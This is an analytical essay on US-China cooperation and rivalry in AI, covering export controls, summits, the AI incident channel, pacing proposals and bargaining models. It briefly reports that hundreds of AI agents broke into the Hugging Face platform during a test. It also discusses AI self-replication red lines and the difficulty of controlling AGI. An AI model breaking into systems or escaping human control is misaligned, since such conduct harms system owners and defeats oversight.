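Companies train and run the most capable models on thousands of specialised chips, most of which the American company Nvidia designs. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the fastest of these chips or the equipment to make them. Nvidia responded with slightly slower chips for Chinese customers, and a year later the department changed its limits to cover those too. Bucknall and colleagues describe the controls as explicitly designed to safeguard an American advantage in AI.

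The United States later relaxed its chip export controls a little. By November 2026 Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip under licence but were ordering few, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. They could also rent time on better chips in data centres abroad, a practice the rule of 16 November was meant to stop.

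The second American complaint is about distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, The Next Web reported that month. The practice is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that one American official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors.

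China began to protect its own technology too. Its draft export controls of October 2026 list 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. They would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not access through a website, and would exempt anything already public. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. The draft suggests Beijing thinks it now has AI technology worth withholding, but Beijing may also want a concession to offer in talks about chips.

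### Declarations and scientists' meetings

In November 2023, ministers and officials from 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England. The United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which describes many of the risks of AI as international and calls for cooperation on them, but sets no limits on what anyone can build. The two countries did not endorse the same texts at the next two summits. China did not sign the ministers' statement in Seoul in May 2024, and the United States refused to sign the statement in Paris in February 2025, which China signed.

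Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which countries recognise shared views or pursue the same goals separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. By these definitions, Bletchley was coordination, and the American and British AI safety institutes collaborated when they tested a model jointly. The American and Chinese governments have announced no comparable joint work.

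The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in England in October 2023, bring together leading researchers from China and the West, including Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed "red lines" for AI. For example, no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, or help people build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September, they called for research into ways to verify that countries respect such limits. The participants speak only for themselves, so their statements do not commit any government.

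These meetings resemble Pugwash, but no published record traces the agenda for official talks to them. Bessent has named uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups as possible subjects for those talks, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. These subjects are close to the scientists' red lines, but AI companies and government agencies had been warning about the same dangers. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, dismisses Pugwash-style meetings as idealistic and expects any controls that matter to come from governments pursuing their own advantage.

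The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. It appointed the panel's 40 members the following February, with the United States voting against. The members include Americans and Chinese, and they serve as individuals. They are to review the evidence on AI's risks and benefits every year without telling governments what to do. China wants the UN to have a central role in governing AI, so China and the United States disagree about where AI should be governed as well as what the rules should be.

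### From Geneva to Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping first discussed AI at a summit in California in November 2023. Six months later, White House and State Department officials met in Geneva with a Chinese delegation led by a foreign ministry official. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese side objected to American restrictions. They issued no joint statement. The two sides planned more rounds but held none before Biden left office.

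At their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed on one sentence affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* quotes the White House statement and notes that an official Chinese summary included the same point. China had never said this before. In the same meeting Xi attacked American export controls, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024), and Biden's advisers were urging the incoming administration to keep them.

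Bucknall and colleagues write that the two leaders also agreed to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command systems, but the sentence does not go that far. A country could use AI to detect missiles, judge whether an attack was real and recommend a response, and still comply by leaving the final decision to a person. The other country could not find out from outside how much that person relied on the AI. In Fearon's terms, cheating might never be detected, but a country would also gain little from it, since few leaders would want to hand that decision to software. The promise may therefore hold even without verification.

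### A channel for accidents

Official talks on AI then lapsed for more than two years, during which Donald Trump returned to office and the two countries fought a trade war. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* reports that the two countries decided to resume talks at the Beijing summit in May 2026. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, who also run the trade talks, lead the new dialogue. They held the first session during economic consultations on 20–23 September, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

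Xi then paid a state visit to Washington, after which both governments announced the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The American list of results, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), describes both measures in almost the same words as the Chinese list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The main difference is that the Americans call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

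Neither list explains what counts as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo sets out what the governments would still have to do:

1. Each would need a domestic rule requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents.
2. They would have to agree how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other.
3. Each would need technical staff to send and interpret the warnings.

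Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Hundreds of agents running on OpenAI models broke into the Hugging Face platform during a test. The channel should be most useful for accidents of this kind, because the government concerned would want to show that it had not ordered an attack. It would have much less reason to report a deliberate attack. Sharing is also risky, because an honest report might reveal how a company's best model works or where its security is weak.

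On 10 November Bessent added that the two sides expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

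### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) relays the Chinese account, in which Xi called for the two countries to communicate and coordinate more on AI's safety risks and to keep AI under human control. The account attributes this call to Xi alone and does not mention weapons.

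On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. No written statement released after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump told reporters that he and Xi wanted some "joint guardrails", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). At the summit, however, Trump had rejected any "globalist regulation" of AI.

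Bessent also described the agreement in more than one way, first speaking of humans being involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and later saying that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, while under the second a commander could approve an operation and leave thousands of smaller decisions to machines. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained which operations count or how anyone would monitor compliance. Seven weeks before the meeting, the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

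The Lima statement covered much less but was the firmer of the two, because both governments put it in writing.

| Contact | Depth | Did it bind anyone? | Could the other side check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Statement of shared views | No | Nothing specific to check |
| Scientists' dialogues | Exchange of views and joint proposals | No | Statements are public |
| Geneva talks | Exchange of views | No | No agreement to check |
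| Nuclear statement | A limit on each side | Politically, not legally | No |
| UN panel | Joint review of evidence | Not governments | Reports are public |
| Dialogue and incident channel | Exchange of warnings and practices | Politically, with details unsettled | A government would know what it received, but not what the other left out |
| Shenzhen understanding | A limit on each side, if Bessent's account is right | Unclear, since it is unwritten | No |

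Limits on what states do are the deepest of the four kinds of cooperation. The nuclear statement is formally such a limit, but it requires about as little as the 1967 ban on stationing nuclear weapons in orbit did. The two governments do little that falls between shallow exchange and unverified promises. They have no joint AI research programme or shared facility, though their scientists still write papers together.

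### How close the two countries are

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while a closed model stays on its owner's computers. The best open-weight models are Chinese. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that on 3 December the leading one, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed model available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October the research group Epoch AI had estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

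These estimates are far below Trump's. In CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he put the American lead at a year or more and mentioned that some people say two years. He did not say what he was measuring.

A gap in months is also hard to interpret without knowing how fast models improve. If some measure of performance doubles every *d* months, a country that is *L* months behind faces a rival ahead by a factor of

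2^(L/d)

A constant lag matters more when progress is faster. With a lag of three months, the leader's performance is about 1.4 times the follower's if performance doubles every six months, and twice the follower's if it doubles every three.

Raschka's figure leaves out models that companies have built but not made available. It also measures the best Chinese open-weight model, which may not be the best Chinese model. Alibaba, for example, launched its newest flagship in November without releasing the weights. Scores can also reflect what developers choose to leave out of training. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi's training, which lowered its result on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in October.

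Computing power matters at least as much as having the best model, because a country with more chips can run more copies of a model and try more experiments. The American lead is much larger in computing power than in models. Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* (2026) reports that American companies spent about $471 billion on AI between 2013 and 2024 and Chinese companies $119 billion. China was reportedly preparing a five-year programme worth $295 billion, roughly what private investors put into American AI in 2025 alone. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmaking is probably many years behind. If distillation explains much of China's progress in models, the small gap between Chinese and American models also depends partly on China's continued access to the American ones.

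The United States and China are therefore close in one respect and far apart in another, as the United States and the Soviet Union were around 1970. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks this makes cooperation harder, because the United States is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. Trump concludes, as Dulles did in 1955, that the leading side should keep its advantage: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

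### Whether this is an "AI cold war"

In *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, He and Heeks reviewed policy documents and 62 academic publications that use the phrase “AI Cold War”. They trace it to an October 2018 *Wired* article. They argue that talk of an AI race suggests only competition, while “cold war” presents the other country as a military threat that calls for exceptional measures.

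Supporters of the phrase have a serious case. AI is dual-use and is spreading through almost every industry, and software is harder to contain within borders than missiles. The American and Chinese armed forces are both investing in it. Successive American administrations have called China the greatest challenge to national security, and Chinese military writers describe AI as a focus of competition between major powers. *Al Majalla* adds that each country now tries to keep its best technology from the other and to draw third countries into its own system of chips and models.

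He and Heeks find three main criticisms in the literature. The first is that people who use the phrase exaggerate China's strength, much as Americans in the 1950s overestimated the number of Soviet bombers and missiles. In one comparison from 2020, American AI companies were worth more than six times as much as Chinese ones. In another, the United States had produced 61 notable models and China 15. This criticism has weakened since those figures were published. A three-month gap in models makes it much harder to defend the claim that China is far behind, although it does not prove that China is a military threat.

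The second criticism is that technology companies have a motive to invoke the Chinese threat, because they can use it to argue against regulation and for government money. On this point, He and Heeks cite critics of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who chaired a national commission on AI and also pursued investments in China. This motive is a good reason to examine the companies' claims carefully, but the claims could still be true.

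The third concerns the phrase's effects. The description may help to make itself true if each government treats the other's military research as a reason to expand its own. It may also discourage joint research and make it harder to agree on rules. He and Heeks are especially interested in the countries it leaves out. South Korea, for example, wants its own chips, data centres and models so that it depends on neither power. The economist Diane Coyle, quoted in *Al Majalla*, similarly argues that European and Gulf states can avoid joining a camp.

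The comparison with the Cold War is strongest for military planning and the control of technology. It is weaker for the economy, because the American and Soviet economies were never as closely connected as the American and Chinese ones. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments discussed chips and AI in the same week as tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction. The comparison is also of little use in predicting whether the two countries can cooperate, since American and Soviet scientists worked together on fusion, vaccines and seismology during the Cold War.

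Scott argues in *Beyond the Space Race* that the space race had clear milestones, such as reaching orbit or landing on the Moon, while AI improves continuously and has no agreed finish line. Trump, by contrast, told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". If Scott is right, there may never be an event after which both sides accept that the contest is over.

### The pattern so far

Little in the record suggests that cooperation has followed rivalry. The two sides are talking even though the contest is undecided and neither has accepted the other's view of who is ahead. Their cooperation has gone no deeper than talks, which is what one would expect if serious cooperation has to wait until the contest is settled. But four years without serious cooperation cannot show that settling the contest would bring it about.

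The strong claim that science comes first is no better supported, because nobody has traced an official commitment to the scientists' meetings. Cooperation did come first in a weaker sense, since American and Chinese researchers worked together on AI long before their governments treated it as a contest. The break in official talks between May 2024 and September 2026 may be half of a cycle, but there has been only one such break, and it coincided with a change of president and a trade war.

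The record so far most resembles the third pattern, in which cooperation and rivalry happen at the same time. New restrictions came within a month of the Bletchley summit, the Geneva talks, the Lima statement and both of the autumn 2026 summits. Some of this is coincidence, because American officials issue restrictions often. Stronger evidence is that the meetings and the restrictions continued despite each other. Bessent said openly that the understanding on military AI would not affect the competition. The cooperation has been shallower than under the American–Soviet satellite agreement of 1962, when the two sides at least exchanged data.

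## What the historical patterns imply for cooperation on AI

American and Chinese officials have agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, but people who want deeper cooperation disagree about how to get it. Some want the United States to secure a lead before it offers terms. Others expect serious agreements only when both countries feel equally exposed to harm. Many researchers would start now with limited technical projects. Sceptics doubt that the history of spaceflight and nuclear weapons is much of a guide to AI.

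### Gaining a lead and then offering terms

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed an "entente" of democracies in an essay called *Machines of Loving Grace*. The proposal depends on four premises:

1. Democracies can get ahead in powerful AI, at least for a while, by securing their supply of chips, building quickly, and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from their adversaries.
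2. They can turn that lead into military superiority and large economic benefits.
3. Other countries will support the coalition in return for a share of the benefits.
4. As the coalition grows, its adversaries will come to prefer the same bargain to further competition.

The American lead in AI may be too short for this. Amodei now says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. INTELSAT, the satellite organisation that the United States founded with its allies, was set up quickly, yet it still took two years to get from an American law to a signed agreement.

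INTELSAT is nevertheless the best historical support for the third premise. Forethought proposes it as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant cognitive work. The United States could have built a satellite system alone but gained more by sharing one, because it wanted influence in developing countries. Its partners accepted American control in return for a share in the system, and the negotiators moved fast by starting with a small group. Forethought recommends much the same for AGI, with weighted votes that would keep the United States in charge while giving its allies a real say.

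Forethought lists several ways in which AGI differs from satellites. Its military uses would matter far more, so the United States might share less. The United States also depends on its allies for AI in a way it did not for satellites, since the most advanced chips come from Taiwan and the machines that print them from the Netherlands. This makes an agreement more valuable to Washington but also gives the allies a reason to hold out for better terms. Forethought claims that INTELSAT is a good model if governments want an international project to build AGI, but not that such a project is the right way to build it.

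The fourth premise has much weaker support, because INTELSAT's members were mostly friends of the United States. The Soviet Union stayed out and founded a competitor. The best example of a rival accepting American terms is Russia's entry into the International Space Station project, but Russia had just lost its empire and needed the money. China today has a growing economy and can expect to catch up. Soviet leaders were in a similar position when they rejected the Baruch Plan in 1946. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* summarises Boudreaux's lesson that a rival will not regard a proposal as fair if it locks in another country's technological advantage.

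Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns on AI risk, objected to the plan for a different reason. The entente assumes that the winner would control the AI it built, but in *The AGI Entente Delusion* Tegmark argued that nobody knows how to control AGI and that companies are closer to building it than to learning how to control it. If so, the country that reaches it first loses along with everyone else. He called the plan fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, whatever one thinks of China. He wanted each government to protect itself by imposing safety standards on its own companies. The United States and China could then press other countries to do the same.

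Tegmark's objection is more damaging than doubts about whether China would accept the terms, because it would hold even if the coalition won easily. It depends on how hard advanced AI is to control, which the history of cooperation cannot settle. Either the American or the Soviet Moon programme could fail without endangering the other country. An AI race in which both sides can lose is closer to the nuclear arms race, except that one side's technical success could itself cause the disaster, while a nuclear war would begin with someone's decision or mistake.

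### Slowing down while staying ahead

By 2026 Amodei had moved some way towards Tegmark's concern. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he worried that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. He wanted independent evaluators to work inside each company, and companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. The United States and other democracies would then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* adds that he thinks any such agreement must address the risk of secret violations.

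The sequence still resembles the entente, with democracies settling terms among themselves before they approach China. Amodei also continued to support limits on China's access to advanced chips, but he would now use part of the lead to work on safety.

Amodei outlined possible legislation on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists its main elements, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, a government power to block unsafe models, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country. If Amodei's main concern is China,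 a verified agreement could address it. But he might still oppose a worldwide pause because he believes that AI will bring great benefits and that companies can build it safely.

If Chinese companies kept up their pace, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would shorten an American lead of six to twelve months by between a sixth and a half, and waiting again for the next generation of models would shorten it by the same amount. These estimates are upper limits, because American companies could do other work while they waited.

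Chinese companies might also slow down if American companies did. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not follow American work. They learn from the outputs of American models, from methods that American companies have already shown to work, and from leaks. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait longer to learn from it, and the gap might barely change. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate its companies without an agreement with China. The argument depends heavily on how much of China's progress comes from following, which is hard to measure from outside.

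David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, objects to the plan for a different reason. He calls it "regulatory capture", meaning large companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Assessments and audits have fixed costs, which a company with one family of models can absorb. Sacks argues that the same rules would not work for the many small models that businesses customise for their own use.

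This is a serious objection to any rule that covers everyone who modifies a model, but a weaker one to rules for the few companies that train the most capable, or frontier, models. In September Sacks had told those companies to slow down on their own if they thought their models were dangerous, and had said that China was very unlikely to join a global agreement, according to The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*. Anthropic has since postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, so companies can act without a law. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to its competitors, and Sacks does not say what would make all of them slow down.

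Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times as calling the September proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. Soviet officials thought much the same of the Baruch Plan. The comparison is a warning for anyone who hopes to combine chip controls with an invitation to negotiate. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects stricter chip controls to strengthen the American position in talks on an AI treaty. They might, once talks have begun, but they also give Beijing a reason to doubt that the talks are about safety.

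### Waiting for parity or shared vulnerability

The second position rests on the idea that rivals limit a technology only when neither expects to win and each can do the other unacceptable harm. The usual evidence is arms control. Boudreaux contrasts the Baruch Plan with the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which on this account became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading.

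The Non-Proliferation Treaty is better evidence that rivals cooperate when both are vulnerable than that they cooperate when they are equally strong. When it was signed in 1968, the United States still had more long-range missiles than the Soviet Union, but each could already destroy the other's cities. The treaty also mainly restricts other countries, since it bars most members from acquiring nuclear weapons but let the superpowers keep theirs in return for a promise to negotiate about them. An equivalent for AI would be a joint effort to keep dangerous systems away from terrorists and criminals, which both governments may want long before they accept limits on themselves.

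Some strategists think the United States and China could also become vulnerable to each other over AI. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues call their version "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each country could sabotage the other's data centres, which would deter both from trying to dominate the world with a vastly superior AI. But unlike nuclear retaliation, which can follow an attack, sabotage has to come before the rival's project succeeds. Each side would therefore need to know how far the other had got, and a false alarm could start the conflict that the threat was supposed to prevent.

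Waiting for parity is risky while one side is still catching up, for the reason Powell gives. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* also describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. In that model, spending more on safety can increase the danger by encouraging developers to release less mature systems sooner.

Shared vulnerability also has to be visible before it can change policy. After Hiroshima, nobody doubted what an atomic bomb could do. Governments still disagree about which AI risks are serious, and Boudreaux considers a broad agreement unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable situation in AI would look like. A severe accident might create that shared idea, as the Cuban missile crisis helped to do for nuclear weapons, but it would be an undesirable way to reach agreement.

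### A large gap or a sense of equality

Researchers have compared INTELSAT, the American nuclear laboratories' exchanges with Russia and China, and the way countries set encryption standards together as precedents for joint AI safety work. The historical cases seem to contradict each other on whether a gap in capability helps cooperation. INTELSAT suggests that ambitious cooperation is easier when one country is far ahead, because the leader can shape the terms and has less to fear from sharing. The Apollo–Soyuz flight suggests almost the opposite, since Soviet leaders agreed to it only when the public regarded the two countries as equals in space.

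The contradiction shrinks when we look at who the partners were and what they shared.

| Case | Partners | Gap in the relevant capability | What they shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELSAT, 1964 | Allies | Large | A commercial service |
| Apollo–Soyuz, 1975 | Rivals | Americans ahead in some areas, but the public saw equals | A prestigious mission |
| American and Russian weapons laboratories, 1994–2005 | Former rivals | Small | Work on warhead safety and security |
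| American and Chinese weapons laboratories, 1994–1999 | Wary partners, later rivals | Large | Protection of nuclear material |

A large gap may help the leader cooperate with allies who want a service and do not have to pretend to be its equals, but a rival whose reputation is at stake needs to look like an equal.

The two conditions can also hold at once. In the Apollo–Soyuz project, the public impression of equality suited Moscow, while the Americans' actual lead in docking meant they had less to lose from working closely with Soviet engineers. This is only one case, though.

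The laboratory exchanges fit less well with the idea that a large gap helps cooperation, because American scientists cooperated more closely with their Russian peers than with Chinese colleagues who knew less. Even allowing for the end of the Cold War, these cases give little reason to think that a bigger lead over China would make American officials more willing to share sensitive research with it.

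An INTELSAT for AI would probably appeal to countries that want access to advanced models and cannot build them. China can build its own and is unlikely to join an organisation in which the United States starts with most of the votes. Arrangements that give both countries the same duties, such as the incident channel of September 2026, look more promising for China.

### What a year's delay would mean

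Two of these positions require time, either to build a lead or to wait for equality. In Fearon's bargaining model, the harm from delay is fairly simple, because the deal on offer stays the same while the states hold out. The following calculation illustrates what happens when the technology changes during the talks, and is not a forecast.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. Over a delay of T months at that rate, it would grow by a factor of

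2^(T/3.6)

Over a one-year delay, the average in Fearon's numerical example, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow by a factor of 2^3.33, or about 10. The best public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours when METR published its results. A year later the figure would be about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. The length would grow about twenty-two-fold in sixteen months, the time the two governments took to renew their science agreement after its original expiry date.

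The answer depends on the measure. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) gives doubling times of seven months for software development and five for cybersecurity, which imply growth of about 3.3 times and 5.3 times in a year. Even a tenfold increase in task length would not make a deal ten times as valuable. But suppose, to see how the model behaves, that some part of the payoffs did rise tenfold and stayed there. The first row below is Fearon's original example.

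| What rises tenfold | Value of winning | Yearly cost of waiting | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 5 | 1 year |
| Value of the better deal | 100 | 5 | 10 years |
| Both | 100 | 50 | 1 year |
| Cost of having no deal | 10 | 50 | About 5 weeks |

If AI raises the value of good terms but not the harm from having no deal, both sides should hold out much longer. If they can foresee this rise, they should start holding out immediately, because the terms they accept today will govern the larger benefits later. If the danger of having no deal grows faster than the value of good terms, they should settle quickly. Faster progress could therefore prolong a standoff or end it, depending on whether leaders see AI mainly as a source of power or of accidents.

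Growth affects enforcement as well. With the invented values used earlier for an even deal, states could tolerate a lag of about 6.9 years in detecting cheating. If the gain from cheating rises tenfold and nothing else changes, the tolerable lag falls to about nine months. If the benefits of the deal and the harm from losing it also rise tenfold, the limit stays at 6.9 years. An agreement on AI would therefore have to become more valuable to its members as fast as cheating became more tempting, or inspectors would have to detect cheating much sooner.

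Fearon's model also assumes that the states' relative power doesn't change. That could remain roughly true even with rapid growth. If China stays six and a half months behind and both countries' figures double every 3.6 months, the American figure is always about 3.5 times the Chinese one. But small changes in the lag would change this ratio a lot. ChinaTalk estimates that the lag would be thirteen and a half months if Chinese companies could not follow American ones, which would make the ratio about 13. New restrictions on chips or access to models could therefore cause the kind of sudden shift in power that worried Powell.

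The terms could also go out of date. Suppose the two governments began discussing a ban on anything more capable than the best American model at the time. With a lag of six or seven months, Chinese companies would pass that level before a year of talks had ended, and American companies would be far beyond it. Negotiators could avoid this by agreeing on procedures, such as what a company must demonstrate before it trains a stronger model, instead of fixing a level. They could also copy INTELSAT's founders and sign a temporary agreement with a date for renegotiation.

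### Starting now with narrow technical work

If waiting does so much harm, the two countries might begin with research that neither has much reason to fear. This can work only if some useful projects reveal little to the other side and produce results that would help governments that later want a larger agreement. The best precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, which gave the American and Soviet governments methods for checking compliance with a treaty on nuclear tests.

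Bucknall and colleagues examined which kinds of AI safety research would be suitable for rivals. They asked four questions about each kind:

- Could the work make AI in general more capable, and so more dangerous?
- Could it help the rival more than oneself?
- Could it expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a power grid or computer network?
- Could it give a partner the opportunity to do damage, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software?

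They then applied the questions to four areas.

| Area | Example | Main difficulty | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a company used to train a model | Inspectors might learn about a data centre's equipment and security | Easier |
| Protocols | A common definition of a reportable AI incident | Governments may favour standards that suit their own companies | Easier |
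| Infrastructure | A shared computing centre for safety research | A partner could use it to build harmful systems | Harder |
| Evaluation | Joint tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks | The tests may reveal secrets or ways to get more out of a model | Harder |

Verification did well because it usually confirms a claim somebody has already made. Checking whether a company trained its model on a particular data set it has named reveals much less than asking what data it used, which could expose valuable secrets. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 limited disclosure in a similar way. Members could photograph one another's territory from the air, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

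Protocols did well for a related reason. Experts reveal little when they write down practices that both sides already know. A protocol on incidents would also be immediately useful to the new American–Chinese incident channel.

Cooperating on evaluation is risky because testers try to find the most that a model can do. For instance, researchers discovered that telling a language model to think step by step greatly improved its answers on many tasks. Such a technique is as good for making a model more useful as it is for testing it. Testing for bias or false statements is less sensitive, so Bucknall and colleagues do not rule out the whole area.

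These judgements are based on reasoning about each area, not on a record of projects that succeeded or failed. They cover only the risks and leave the benefits for later work, so cooperation in an area can be rated low-risk and still achieve little. Verification seems the more valuable of the two easier areas, because an agreement may not be worth negotiating if nobody can check compliance.

A rival could sabotage verification tools. International and American encryption standards, for example, once included a random-number generator that many cryptographers now believe the US National Security Agency had designed with a back door. Openness can help prevent this. In 1997, the American standards agency invited designs for a new encryption method from around the world, published them and let outside experts try to break them. It chose a Belgian design in 2000. Bucknall and colleagues recommend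 similar openness for AI verification, with rewards for anyone who finds a flaw.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, over 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research. Fist and colleagues wrote their recommendations in response. They are unsure whether slowing down would do more good than harm, but they want verification technology ready in case countries that distrust each other need it. They also want the United States to extend its lead over China, partly to gain leverage in negotiations.

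These aims may conflict. Many proposals for verification rely on counting chips or building checking devices into them. China would have good reason to distrust a device in an American chip, especially while Washington was restricting chip exports to hold it back. Joint development might reduce that distrust, but for complex technology it requires close contact between experts, which Ding found depends on trust.

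The history also suggests limits to what technical work can achieve by itself. The verification experiment took place thirty years after American and Soviet experts first met to discuss monitoring, under a Soviet leader who wanted an agreement. Good instruments can still shorten the delay once leaders want an agreement, which would matter a lot if AI keeps improving at close to its present rate.

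### Whether the precedents apply to AI at all

Sceptics can object that all these arguments are based on technologies unlike AI. Governments ran the Cold War's nuclear and space programmes, but private companies build the leading AI models. AI progress also has no recognised end, as the Moon race did. Anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it, so models are harder to track than missiles, whose silos satellites can photograph.

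*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz's review of 43 works, collects many such differences. AI has uses throughout the economy, while a nuclear weapon has one purpose. AI also develops faster and less predictably, and governments do not agree on its dangers. Several of the works discuss an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants. Critics reply that software is much harder to monitor than uranium, and that the nuclear agency has often struggled to enforce its rules.

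Hatz accepts these differences but still thinks the comparison is useful, because understanding why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is instructive, and because the early plans for international control show that governments have seriously considered giving up a powerful technology. This is a reasonable argument for studying the history, but it gives less support for using one case to predict what the United States and China will do.

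The role of companies is probably the most important difference for a negotiator. A president could order the air force to stop building missiles, but needs legal authority to stop a private company from training a model. The leading American companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026, and VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement two months later. Trump opposes binding rules, and Wiblin notes that Congress would need two thirds of both houses to override a veto. Until the United States can bind its own companies, China has little reason to rely on an American promise that they will slow down. Amodei's proposed legislation therefore matters for diplomacy, even though it would apply only within the United States.

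AI remains within the reach of governments even when companies own it. Nvidia redesigned its chips to comply with American export controls, and Comsat, a private company, managed INTELSAT's satellites under an agreement between states. Private ownership does add a step to negotiations, because each government has to reach terms with its own industry as well as with its rival.

AI development has no finish line, but neither did the nuclear arms race, and the United States and the Soviet Union still agreed on limits in 1972 while it was going on. Governments can also create milestones. Amodei has suggested checkpoints at which a company would have to show that a model of a given capability was safe before developing it further, and two countries could in principle adopt the same checkpoints.

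Counting what an agreement limits is a more serious problem. SALT I limited missile launchers but not warheads, because satellites could see only the launchers. If AI follows that example, governments will limit chips and data centres before they limit models. Two of the works in Hatz's review support this approach. Baker argues that inspectors could manage the problem if they concentrated on hardware, and Sastry and colleagues point out that only a few companies can make the most advanced chips.

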